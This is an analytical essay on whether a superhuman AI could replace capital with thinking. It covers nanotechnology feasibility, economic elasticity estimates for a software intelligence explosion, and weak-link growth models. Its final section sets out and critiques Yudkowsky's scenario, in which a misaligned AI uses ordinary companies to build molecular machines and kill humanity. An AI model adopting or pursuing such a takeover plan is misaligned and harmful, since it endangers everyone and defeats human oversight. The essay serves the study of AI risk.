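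The model and robot took 22% to 59% less time on the last run of a repeated task than on the first. For its final task, the model combined the programs it had saved earlier to make a soft material that conducts electricity. Its two samples had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, and a sample that people made by hand from the same recipe measured 0.71.

Xu and colleagues ran each condition of the experiment only once, on one bench, with a human operator who refilled containers and changed cables. When they made the model start again without its saved files, it took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long on the tasks it finished, and it cracked a mould on another task. They have not yet tried the files in a second laboratory. The 0.8 grams presumably depends on the beaker and on how the arm tips it, so another robot would need to take its own measurement. The files would still show what to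 measure, which is most of what a visitor to a working laboratory used to learn.

Video may help pass on a practical skill even when nobody knows which detail matters. NVIDIA, which supplies technology to the robotics company Skild AI, reports that Skild's model can carry out an unfamiliar task of up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant or brewing coffee, after watching one recording of it. A film of the TEA laser would have shown the frame that held up the capacitor, and a robot copying the film would have built the frame without understanding why it was needed.

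Tacit knowledge seems to be a weaker obstacle for an AI than it was for Collins's physicists, because a skill learned by one robot can be copied to any number of similar robots. But the first robot still has to practise, and the robots themselves are capital that someone has to own.

### The nanotechnology debate

The strong claim that a mind can do without tools has usually rested on molecular nanotechnology, so this technology is the most important test of it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed machines the size of large molecules that could build almost any stable object piece by piece. They would hold other molecules and press them together at exact positions, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules float around and meet at random.

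Such a machine, which Drexler called an assembler, could also build copies of itself. In one of his examples a machine takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and each copy then does the same. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so by the end there are

2^36 ≈ 69 billion machines

The proposal matters so much for the question of capital because anyone with one working assembler, a design and a supply of raw material could grow a factory instead of buying it. Takeover scenarios have relied on this possibility. Equipment would be needed only to make the first assembler.

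Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that nobody would ever make an assembler. His first objection, "fat fingers", was that a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and to control them all an assembler would need several fingers in a space about a nanometre across. The fingers are made of atoms too, so they would not fit. His second objection, "sticky fingers", was that an atom that bonds to the finger carrying it may not come off.

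Drexler replied that he had never proposed separate fingers for every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that assemble proteins) bring molecules together in the right position without fingers. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only what the chemistry of water allows, which excludes steel and silicon crystals. Drexler said that his machines would work dry, with mechanical conveyors. Living cells prove that some kind of molecular assembly is possible, but not that a dry, rigid version is, and the two men had no experiment to settle the matter.

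titotal reviewed in 2023 what had happened when people tried. In the early 2000s the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which wanted to build objects out of diamond because it is so stiff. It hoped to have mass assembly working by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Most of the collaboration's work was calculation. In one paper the researchers used density functional theory to simulate a tiny tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms, presses them onto a diamond surface and pulls away. Pressing the carbon on was easy because it lowered the energy by about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away and leaving the carbon behind took about 5 electronvolts, which was more than it took to tear the carbon back off the surface. The carbon stayed on the surface in only one of five trial simulations with a germanium tool, and in none with a silicon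 tool. The same calculations suggested that two tools would fuse if their tips met. These results quantify Smalley's sticky-fingers problem, but in a later, more detailed simulation the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

Only one experimental group joined. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had criticized Drexler's ideas, spent ten months trying to work on diamond with an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. His group got a few poor images. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time the tip lost its shape, the group had to move it to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. They gave up on diamond and moved to silicon, where they managed to flip a mechanical switch made of atoms.

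So the project never deposited a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used such a microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, more than thirty years after IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms on a flat surface. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. In 1999, Yudkowsky had written that he expected the technology by 2010.

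The slow progress is weak evidence about what a large, well-funded effort could do, because only one experimental group worked on the problem, and for less than a year. With better judgement, the group might also have chosen silicon from the start and saved the ten months.

titotal thought this line of research was fairly dead, but it has revived a little. In 2025 a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies put specially made molecules on a silicon surface and used them to take a picture of the microscope's tip. The same molecules could then pull single hydrogen atoms off the tip, again and again. Not knowing the exact shape of the tip had troubled experimenters for decades, so this is real progress. It is also still a long way from a machine that builds anything.

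### Could it work at the first attempt?

Another critic of Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that nobody, however intelligent, could build self-replicating nanobots on the first try. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have already measured every component on it. No such components exist for nanomachines, and only experiments on nanomachines can show how their parts behave. The critic added that an AI could not collect this data secretly during unrelated work, because unrelated experiments would measure something else. On this view, the AI would need years of help from first-rate laboratories.

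Yudkowsky replied that the same kind of argument would have implied in 2008 that a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. People did tell him so at the time, and then AlphaFold, which is far from superintelligent, solved most of the problem from existing data. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats today's difficulties as permanent, but it is much weaker evidence about nanomachines, because AlphaFold learned from a large archive of measured proteins and nobody has measured a working diamond assembler. Another commenter pointed out that existing data on ordinary substances also contain information about how molecules interact. For example, the way water warms up depends on the forces among huge numbers of molecules. An AI could use such data to check its simulations, but it would then be relying on those simulations for a situation very different from the ones measured.

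His second point was that a designer can choose easy cases. In 2008 he had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve the folding of some proteins, chosen for being predictable. The history of protein design supports him. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape not seen in nature, and it folded as planned, 17 years before AlphaFold could reliably predict how natural proteins fold. In 2025 the group reported enzymes designed from scratch that sped up a multi-step reaction, which it found after testing relatively few candidates.

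This is probably the best evidence in the debate for the strong position, because the designers skipped most of the trial and error that nature needed. It supports that position most strongly for machines made of protein. Bacteria can already make almost any protein from its DNA sequence, so the tools exist, and Baker's group could learn from decades of measurements. In Yudkowsky's scenario, proteins are a first stage that builds something sturdier. titotal asks how a soft, wobbling protein machine would solve the chemical problems that come next, such as tools that stick to each other. A restricted design for that later stage would have to use parts that nobody has made.

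The commenter who gave the example of water also compared the task to designing electronics. Engineers simulate a transistor in great detail once, then treat it as a simple block in a larger circuit. An AI could likewise use its computing power to simulate a few molecular parts, then combine them with little further computation. That would work well if the simulations of the parts were right, which manufacturers can check for transistors by measuring them.

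Small machines might at least make experiments fast. Yudkowsky and Soares advise a fast thinker to look for quick tests, and at this scale a tool can pull away from a surface in far less than a millionth of a second. But Moriarty's ten months went to preparing surfaces and repairing tips, not to waiting for atoms to move. An AI would benefit from this speed only after it had an instrument that could run one test after another without long preparation, and building that instrument is much of the problem. Once a first generation of molecular machines worked, they might do the preparation themselves, and progress could then become very fast.

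One commenter on titotal's review guessed that, given a million superintelligences and an obedient nation to work for them, there was a 50% chance of some extremely powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible in principle, but did not believe that a million superintelligences could invent it in a year. titotal expected experiments to be the limit, because human staff work at human speed and an automated laboratory would take years to build. The commenter thought such a laboratory might take less than a year. Both admitted they were guessing. The commenter, who was the more optimistic of the two, assumed the AI would have a whole country's workers and factories, which is a great deal of capital.

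### Renting

An actor who cannot afford equipment can often pay to use someone else's. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and have TSMC make them, as 金融界's article notes, so they don't have to buy lithography machines for those chips.

The saving can be very large. If a $400 million machine processes 125 wafers an hour, the rate ASML's earlier machines reached, and runs half the time for five years, it will expose about 2.7 million wafers, at a machine cost of roughly $150 each. A finished wafer needs several such exposures and hundreds of other steps, so it costs far more, but a customer who wants a few wafers pays for only a tiny share of the factory. This works only if somebody else has already paid to build the factory.

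Laboratories can be rented in the same way, as OpenAI did when it ran GPT-5's experiments on Ginkgo's robots. Xu and colleagues report that an earlier system, ChemCrow, planned four chemical syntheses and carried them out on a cloud-connected platform. But they also cite a test in which language models sent instructions to an automated chemistry laboratory. Experts judged that only a quarter of the 607 protocols could be carried out, though better models will presumably write better instructions.

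A customer who rents a laboratory gets its staff's tacit knowledge along with its machines. Someone who orders a protein does not need to know how to handle the bacteria that make it, because the supplier's technicians have done it thousands of times. Access to this skill may be worth more to an AI without hands than the money saved by renting.

Renting works best for things that many customers want, since they share the cost, and gets harder as the request becomes more unusual. In September 2026, ten High NA machines were running at four customers, so anyone who needed one had very few owners to ask, and those owners could refuse. A machine that assembles diamond atom by atom can't be rented at all, because no one has built one.

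## How well does thinking substitute for capital in economic estimates?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Economists usually estimate it from how firms respond to prices. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of machines. The elasticity is 0.5 if firms respond by using about 5% more machines per worker, and 2 if they use about 20% more. Economists call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

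### What unlimited thinking would yield

The constant-elasticity production function turns this number into a prediction about output:

*Y* = (*a* × *K*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is output, such as the speed of research. *K* is capital and *L* is labour, which here means thinking. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital counts compared with thinking, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. The formula assumes that σ stays the same regardless of the amounts of capital and labour.

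Suppose *K*, *L* and *Y* all start at 1, and thinking then grows without limit while capital stays fixed. If σ is below 1, *r* is negative, so *L*^*r* shrinks towards zero and only the capital term remains. Output can then never exceed

highest *Y* = (1/*a*)^(σ/(1 − σ))

If capital and thinking have equal weight, 1/*a* is 2. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, unlimited thinking can at most double output (2^1). With an elasticity of 0.8, it can raise output to at most 16 times its starting level (2^4). At an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no ceiling on output.

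| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no limit |

The row for 0.5 is the same as Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. Giving capital more weight lowers the ceilings. With a weight of two-thirds, they fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 16 to about 5.

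The elasticity of substitution between thinking and capital makes only a modest difference to output when thinking increases tenfold. If thinking increases a millionfold, output could double or grow 250,000-fold, depending on the elasticity. Economists have to estimate the elasticity from small changes, while the dispute about superhuman AI concerns very large ones.

### Four AI companies

AI research is where economists have come closest to directly measuring the elasticity between thinking and capital. To test an idea for a better AI system, researchers usually train a model and see how well it does. This takes research compute, the computing power a developer uses for experiments rather than for training or serving its products. Research compute is the capital here, and the researchers supply the thinking.

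This elasticity matters because it affects whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. If thinking and research compute are complements, the fixed supply of compute would soon limit how much progress more thinking could produce.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one firm in one year from 2014 to 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If firms minimize their costs, the slope of that relationship is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor.

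Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between compute and thinking, which makes them strong substitutes. They then redefined capital as the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of the largest models, because researchers may need these more than a certain amount of computation. They measured that number by dividing a firm's research compute by the compute it used for training. The estimate became −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative elasticity, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, and extra thinking alone adds nothing.

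A simplified example shows why the answer reverses when compute is measured in experiments instead of calculations. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, the largest models come to need 100 times as many calculations, and a firm buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in calculations, use per researcher rises a hundredfold when the price falls tenfold, so the elasticity of substitution is 2. But one experiment at the scale of the largest models now costs ten times as much, and the firm still runs as many of them per researcher as before, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

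Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the first estimate, which is that adding the size of the training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer if the raw amount of compute were the right measure. The second estimate has a worse problem because they had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments is constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

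The other data are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each firm was using. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and, with equal weights, would cap progress at about 300 times the starting speed. The margin of error around 0.89 includes 1, so we can't tell from this estimate whether there is a ceiling.

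Both estimates also treat all researchers as equally good, so at best they measure what a firm gains from more researchers. The dispute about superhuman intelligence is mostly about the gains from better researchers.

### Epoch's case and Davidson's reply

Before these estimates existed, people argued from other industries. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that thinking and experiments are complements. It had earlier estimated that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input. It had also warned, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, that leaving out experiments would make the case for an explosion look too strong.

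Epoch's main number comes from the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing was 0.7. If labour and capital are weighted equally, adding labour without adding capital can raise speed to at most about five times its starting level. Epoch adds that, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress in algorithms, each about three- to fourfold a year. Researchers have also automated much of their programming and bench work already, without a dramatic rise in discoveries.

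Epoch AI admits that none of this evidence is strong. A rush of money and talent into AI could have sped up both compute and algorithms without either depending on the other. The manufacturing estimate is about whether more workers can replace machines in a factory, which is a very different question from whether better ideas can replace experiments. Epoch accepts that AI research might be unusual, with an elasticity of 1 or more, but thinks an explosion should be considered unlikely until someone shows that it is.

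In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson says he had heard that economists' estimates imply elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, these would cap AI progress at between 2 and 100 times today's speed, however many superintelligent researchers are at work. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible because such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early, design better ones, and optimise every part of the software. Estimates from manufacturing probably overstate the bottleneck, since a washing machine factory has no real equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

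He also points out that the estimates cover the effect of having more workers, but not of having smarter or faster ones. In a survey by Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are too few to settle the question, but they do concern the quality of thinking, which the estimates leave out.

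Davidson's most damaging objection is that such estimates extrapolate far beyond their data. The ratio of labour to capital in the data typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that range, and economists mostly use it because it is mathematically convenient. This objection weakens Epoch's ceiling of five and optimistic predictions from Whitfill and Wu's 2.58 equally.

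Davidson notes that enough AIs could, in principle, work out the result of a neural network experiment by doing the network's arithmetic in their heads. He doesn't think this is practical, because the AIs also run on chips and would need far more computation to do the arithmetic this way than the experiment would have used.

His own best guess is that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. He thinks the exact value matters little at first. With a thousand times as much thinking, research would go about 10 times as fast at the bottom of that range and 32 times as fast at the top. Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could have the effect of 100,000 times as much training compute within a year. That is much higher than the manufacturing estimate would suggest, but still below 50%.

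### Automated research on a fixed number of chips

The production function describes research at one moment. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms would also let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu describe this with a second equation:

rate of improvement in *A* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, and *F* is the research effort calculated from thinking and compute using the first formula. θ (theta) is a scaling constant. φ (phi) determines whether new ideas become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers hindering each other.

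With compute fixed, whether progress explodes depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If the elasticity is below 1, *F* has a ceiling, and progress explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. Ideas would then get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

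An elasticity of exactly 1 is not enough to guarantee an explosion either. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that in the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models' algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, each doubling of the combined inputs came with slightly less than a doubling of efficiency, a return of about 0.96. An explosion needs a return above 1. If compute stops growing, only the third of the effort that comes from thinking can still grow, so the return drops to about 0.3. The paper's other estimates, based on the number of published papers, started above 1 but fell below it when compute was held constant.

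The figures could be too high or too low. For example, they leave out university research, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly, and including it would raise the estimated return.

Davidson raises a different objection, that the number of experiments can grow even when compute is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because developers use the gain to build more capable models. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and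 he sees no sign that it did.

That is a good argument against a strict limit, but *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab, offers evidence pointing the other way. According to the paper, the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and check. An AI restricted to small experiments might then make many discoveries but miss the valuable ones, unless it was much better than people at predicting which small results would carry over to large models.

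*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a later model of automated research, in which the numbers of chips and human researchers are fixed. Research consists of many tasks that are complements, and AI can do only some of them. Better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

The first kind of improvement eventually reaches a limit because the same number of people still have to do everything else, while the second raises that limit. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do makes the limit four times as high, since half as many tasks slow the work and each gets twice as many people. This model leaves out the compute that experiments use, so it does not show whether thinking can replace experiments. But the same arithmetic would apply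 to the share of research that requires large experiments, if a better AI could reduce that share.

In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, tried to work out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress already sustains itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and say it has been rising. They still list compute for experiments as a possible limit on progress, along with human labour and data.

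### Fewer chips and too little practice

China may soon provide a cruder test of how far ideas can replace chips. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with the matter told reporters that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects to wait a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all access to this computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

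If the forecast is right, Moonshot's researchers could not fully make up for the compute shortage by thinking. But the report does not say how much of its compute Moonshot would lose. If Moonshot released models half as often after losing half its compute, its researchers would have made up for none of the loss, whereas if it had lost nine-tenths, they would have made up for most of it. The forecast also covers the compute for training the released models, which even perfect foresight about experiments would not replace.

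American companies are also slowing Chinese developers by getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This has helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. Z.AI has meanwhile released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, a better idea substituted for making the model roughly three times larger.

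Success in AI research might also not carry over to other work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that most skills can be practised only in the world. People have written much about closing business deals or governing countries, but they have rarely recorded each step as they did it. Reed compares learning from such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. If there are no examples of the work itself, the ability to learn more from each one does not help.

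Reed thinks simulation would not fill the gap, because an isolated AI could not tell whether it was improving. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. According to Reed, software maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. In business, some data don't exist until customers decide what to buy. AI companies would therefore have to put their systems to work throughout the economy, which Reed expects to be "laborious, painful and expensive".

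Reed calls some of these claims bombastic and partly guesswork. The argument is most convincing for skills that depend on how other people react, and weaker for chemistry or engineering, where an AI can calculate some results and check others on a bench. An AI that learns quickly might also need very little practice, as Claude did when it learned to pour accurately. Reed doubts that anyone could develop a very good general learner without testing it on a wide range of real problems. But customers pay for useful work, so a developer could earn money from much of the practice, even if it took years.

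### Weak links

A whole economy has many more inputs than thinking and chips. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as quoted in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. The article imagines research with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting liquids into test tubes. Each step depends on the other, so even if an AI summarises papers instantly, someone still has to pipette. Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed that growth could explode if AI took over every task in making both goods and ideas.

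*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops this into a model of the American economy. Its essential tasks are "weak links", so named because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Amodei's limiting factors are weak links in this sense. In the model, output comes from many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, usually 0.3. Even if machines did every task but one infinitely well, total output would be no larger than the output of the last task.

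The ceiling on how much AI could raise output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. If AI did all of that work infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI did half of all paid labour, or a third of the economy, infinitely well. Output would then rise by 19% with an elasticity of 0.3 (they give 18%), but would be 3.4 times as large with 0.75. Doing 95% of all tasks infinitely well would multiply output by 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3, and the remaining 5% would limit any further growth.

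Epoch AI went through 14 of medical scientists' duties and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, such as writing articles and grant applications. The other eight, which included preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes, give some idea of what would hold research back. If all 14 took equal time and the six became instantaneous, the job would go 1.75 times as fast. This estimate assumes that nobody finds another way to do the other eight.

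Jones and Tonetti checked their model against history. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had improved as fast as they did but never taken over new tasks, 87% of private-sector productivity growth over that period would not have happened. Most of the growth therefore depended on giving machines more tasks. This supports the idea of weak links, but it also means that people kept removing weak links for seventy years.

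Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half the estimate, their model no longer shows that machines improved much faster than workers did. The elasticity of 0.3 is also an assumption, although they cite the economist Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour.

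If AI continues the historical pattern, the model predicts that average income in 2060 will be only 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti consider even this explosion slow, and it happens only when machines take over the last weak links.

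### Removing the weak link

Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed. They allow for new ways of doing each task, so a farmer can till the soil by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor, but someone or something must still till it. Critics think an intelligent agent would redesign the whole process to remove the weak link. Barcodes on a warehouse floor are a small example, since they let robots work without good vision.

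Economists tend to find higher elasticities of substitution over long periods than over short ones. Davidson cites Charles Jones's 2003 explanation that firms with a sudden surplus of labour lack the equipment to use it well at first, but over time invent ways of working that suit what they have. Davidson thinks AI researchers who think very fast could do this in days or weeks, so the low short-run elasticity would matter only briefly. He also calls AI research a "strongest link" problem. If a developer can get better AI through small experiments, cleverer designs or better use of existing models, only one of these has to work.

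This reply is fairly convincing for AI research, since researchers can try a new method by changing some code. A manufacturer who redesigns a process usually has to buy different machines, so the long-run elasticity for factories partly reflects years of new investment. Researchers running the rentosertib trial would still have to wait for changes in patients' lungs, unless they found a quicker surrogate endpoint.

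Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the more modest criticism that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model come from a single pool and are not aimed at any particular task. In reality, people who can see a bottleneck have a strong reason to work on it. The Human Genome Project's improved sequencing machines are an example. How much targeting bottlenecks helps depends on whether effort can speed up the slowest task.

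The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones's model but rejects its assumption about human labour, and expects much faster growth than Jones does. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts general-purpose robots as capable as a typical worker by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks the low elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, but still expects weak links after 2030, mostly physical ones such as energy. In this forecast, intelligence replaces workers, but growth still needs capital in the form of robots and power stations.

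All these estimates are about production, which requires every essential task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can be enough to do great harm. His example is a person who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

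## Could a misaligned AI do without much money because it thinks well?

In June 2022 Yudkowsky sketched how a misaligned AI with little more than internet access could defeat humanity. It would design machines the size of molecules, get ordinary companies to make the first parts, and use those parts to build something powerful enough to kill everyone before anybody could react. Without the details, the argument has three premises:

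1. A superhuman intelligence can design the technology by thinking about data that already exist.
2. Companies that take orders from the public can make the first version.
3. That version works at the first attempt, or after very few.

If all three are true, the AI needs hardly any money, few experiments and little time.

Yudkowsky called the scenario his "lower-bound model", meaning that a sufficiently powerful AI could do at least this well and might find a better plan, so showing that this plan would fail doesn't refute him. His critics have still mostly examined this plan, because they can't check one that nobody has described. A Lawfare review of his later book with Soares still treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

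### Thirty years of human hands

Nikita Sokolsky replied to Yudkowsky about a week later in *Contra EY*. He objected that the scenario assumes the third premise without stating it. Human inventors need a lot of trial and error, and he saw no reason to think an AI could skip it.

To estimate how long that takes, Sokolsky looked first at some famously quick projects. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Apollo 8 left for the Moon 134 days after NASA decided to send it there. He set these aside because the engineers had decades of earlier work to build on. For a machine unlike anything that exists, he preferred to compare technologies that started with little behind them:

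| Technology | What Sokolsky measured | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Start of the Wright brothers' work to the first mass-produced aircraft | 27 |
| Submarine | Working prototype to the first one able to sink a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's paper on relativity to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First laboratory synthesis to mass production | 36 |
| LED lighting | Experimental device to commercial lighting | at least 30 |
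| Digital photography | Development until it beat film on cost and quality | about 30 |

His other argument is that an AI runs on computers that can't move, so people would have to do its physical work. Even a pencil takes wood, graphite, rubber, lacquer and metal from several countries and, by his count, the work of tens of millions of people. An AI that killed everyone would lose the workers who keep its power stations and chip factories running. It also couldn't take over the factories by computer. A commenter Sokolsky quotes points out that even highly automated factories make only specific products, and need people to bring in materials and refit the machines for anything new. Making chips takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks, even in a factory that already has the right equipment.

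Sokolsky therefore predicted that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people. He didn't find this very reassuring, since he thought Yudkowsky would probably be right in the long run.

The 30-year figure depends heavily on when Sokolsky starts counting. He starts in 1905 for the atomic bomb, but nobody knew about nuclear fission until December 1938, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years later. The figure also depends on when he stops counting. Factories built roughly 200,000 aircraft during the First World War, which ended only 15 years after the Wright brothers' first flight.

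Much of the remaining time had little to do with experiments. One commenter on *Contra EY* objected that for much of those 63 years hardly anyone was under pressure to develop submarines, and that some inventions had to wait for better materials. Katalin Karikó, whose research made the mRNA vaccines possible, spent years failing to win grants, and her university demoted her in 1995. An AI that badly wanted a technology wouldn't lose years to lack of interest, and it would do the thinking much faster.

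Suppose that in a typical 30-year case people ignored the idea for ten years, spent ten more thinking, raising money and coordinating, and spent the last ten on tests and construction. An AI that eliminated the first twenty years would still need the last ten, or fewer if it could also reduce the number of tests. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Sokolsky's cases show how long people took, which may be several times as long as the physical work required.

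But his list is also biased in the other direction, because it contains only technologies that eventually worked. It omits commercial fusion power, for example, which researchers still haven't achieved after more than seventy years.

People can reach almost any answer by choosing a different comparison, such as how fast fruit flies multiply. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this "reference class tennis". Almost nobody has done what it proposes instead, which is to choose one specific technology, state how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they can use, and then estimate how long the technology would take them.

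*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) comes close to estimating how quickly industry could build the robots that Sokolsky's AI would need. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He calculates that an economy in which machines did all the work could double its physical output about once a year, using the production methods of 2017. Reaching that rate would take time, because today's factories make few robots. In his model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

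If that is right, 30 years is much too long an estimate for replacing human labour. But Binder counts from the point when AI can already do any human job, including steering robots, and he expects investors to invest heavily. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The short timescale therefore requires a great deal of other people's capital and governments that allow the construction, and an AI working alone with a few thousand dollars would have neither.

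An AI might also not need to replace the whole supply chain. The commenter who raised the submarines noted that making a handful of pencils is much easier than building a pencil industry. A small quantity of a special material might be enough for some purposes, but an AI would eventually need new chips to survive without people, and chips have one of the longest supply chains.

### What five uncertain steps add up to

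titotal divided Yudkowsky's scenario into five steps. For each, the question was whether an AI could get it right within the first few tries, with almost no experiments. titotal thought it would be easy to pass for a human customer, unlikely that the AI could design a working first machine this way, and probably impossible to predict the last two steps well enough. If one necessary step fails, the whole plan fails. titotal therefore put the chance that at least one step would defeat the AI above 99%.

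This is a fair objection to a plan that has to work immediately and has no alternatives. But an AI can succeed at a step it couldn't predict. titotal accepts this for the middle step, where the AI would make mistakes but could recover from them. An unpredictable step ruins the plan only if the AI can't repeat it and has no other way to do it. titotal also presents the estimates as guesses about this one plan, doubts that a real AI would choose it, and doesn't conclude that a takeover is impossible.

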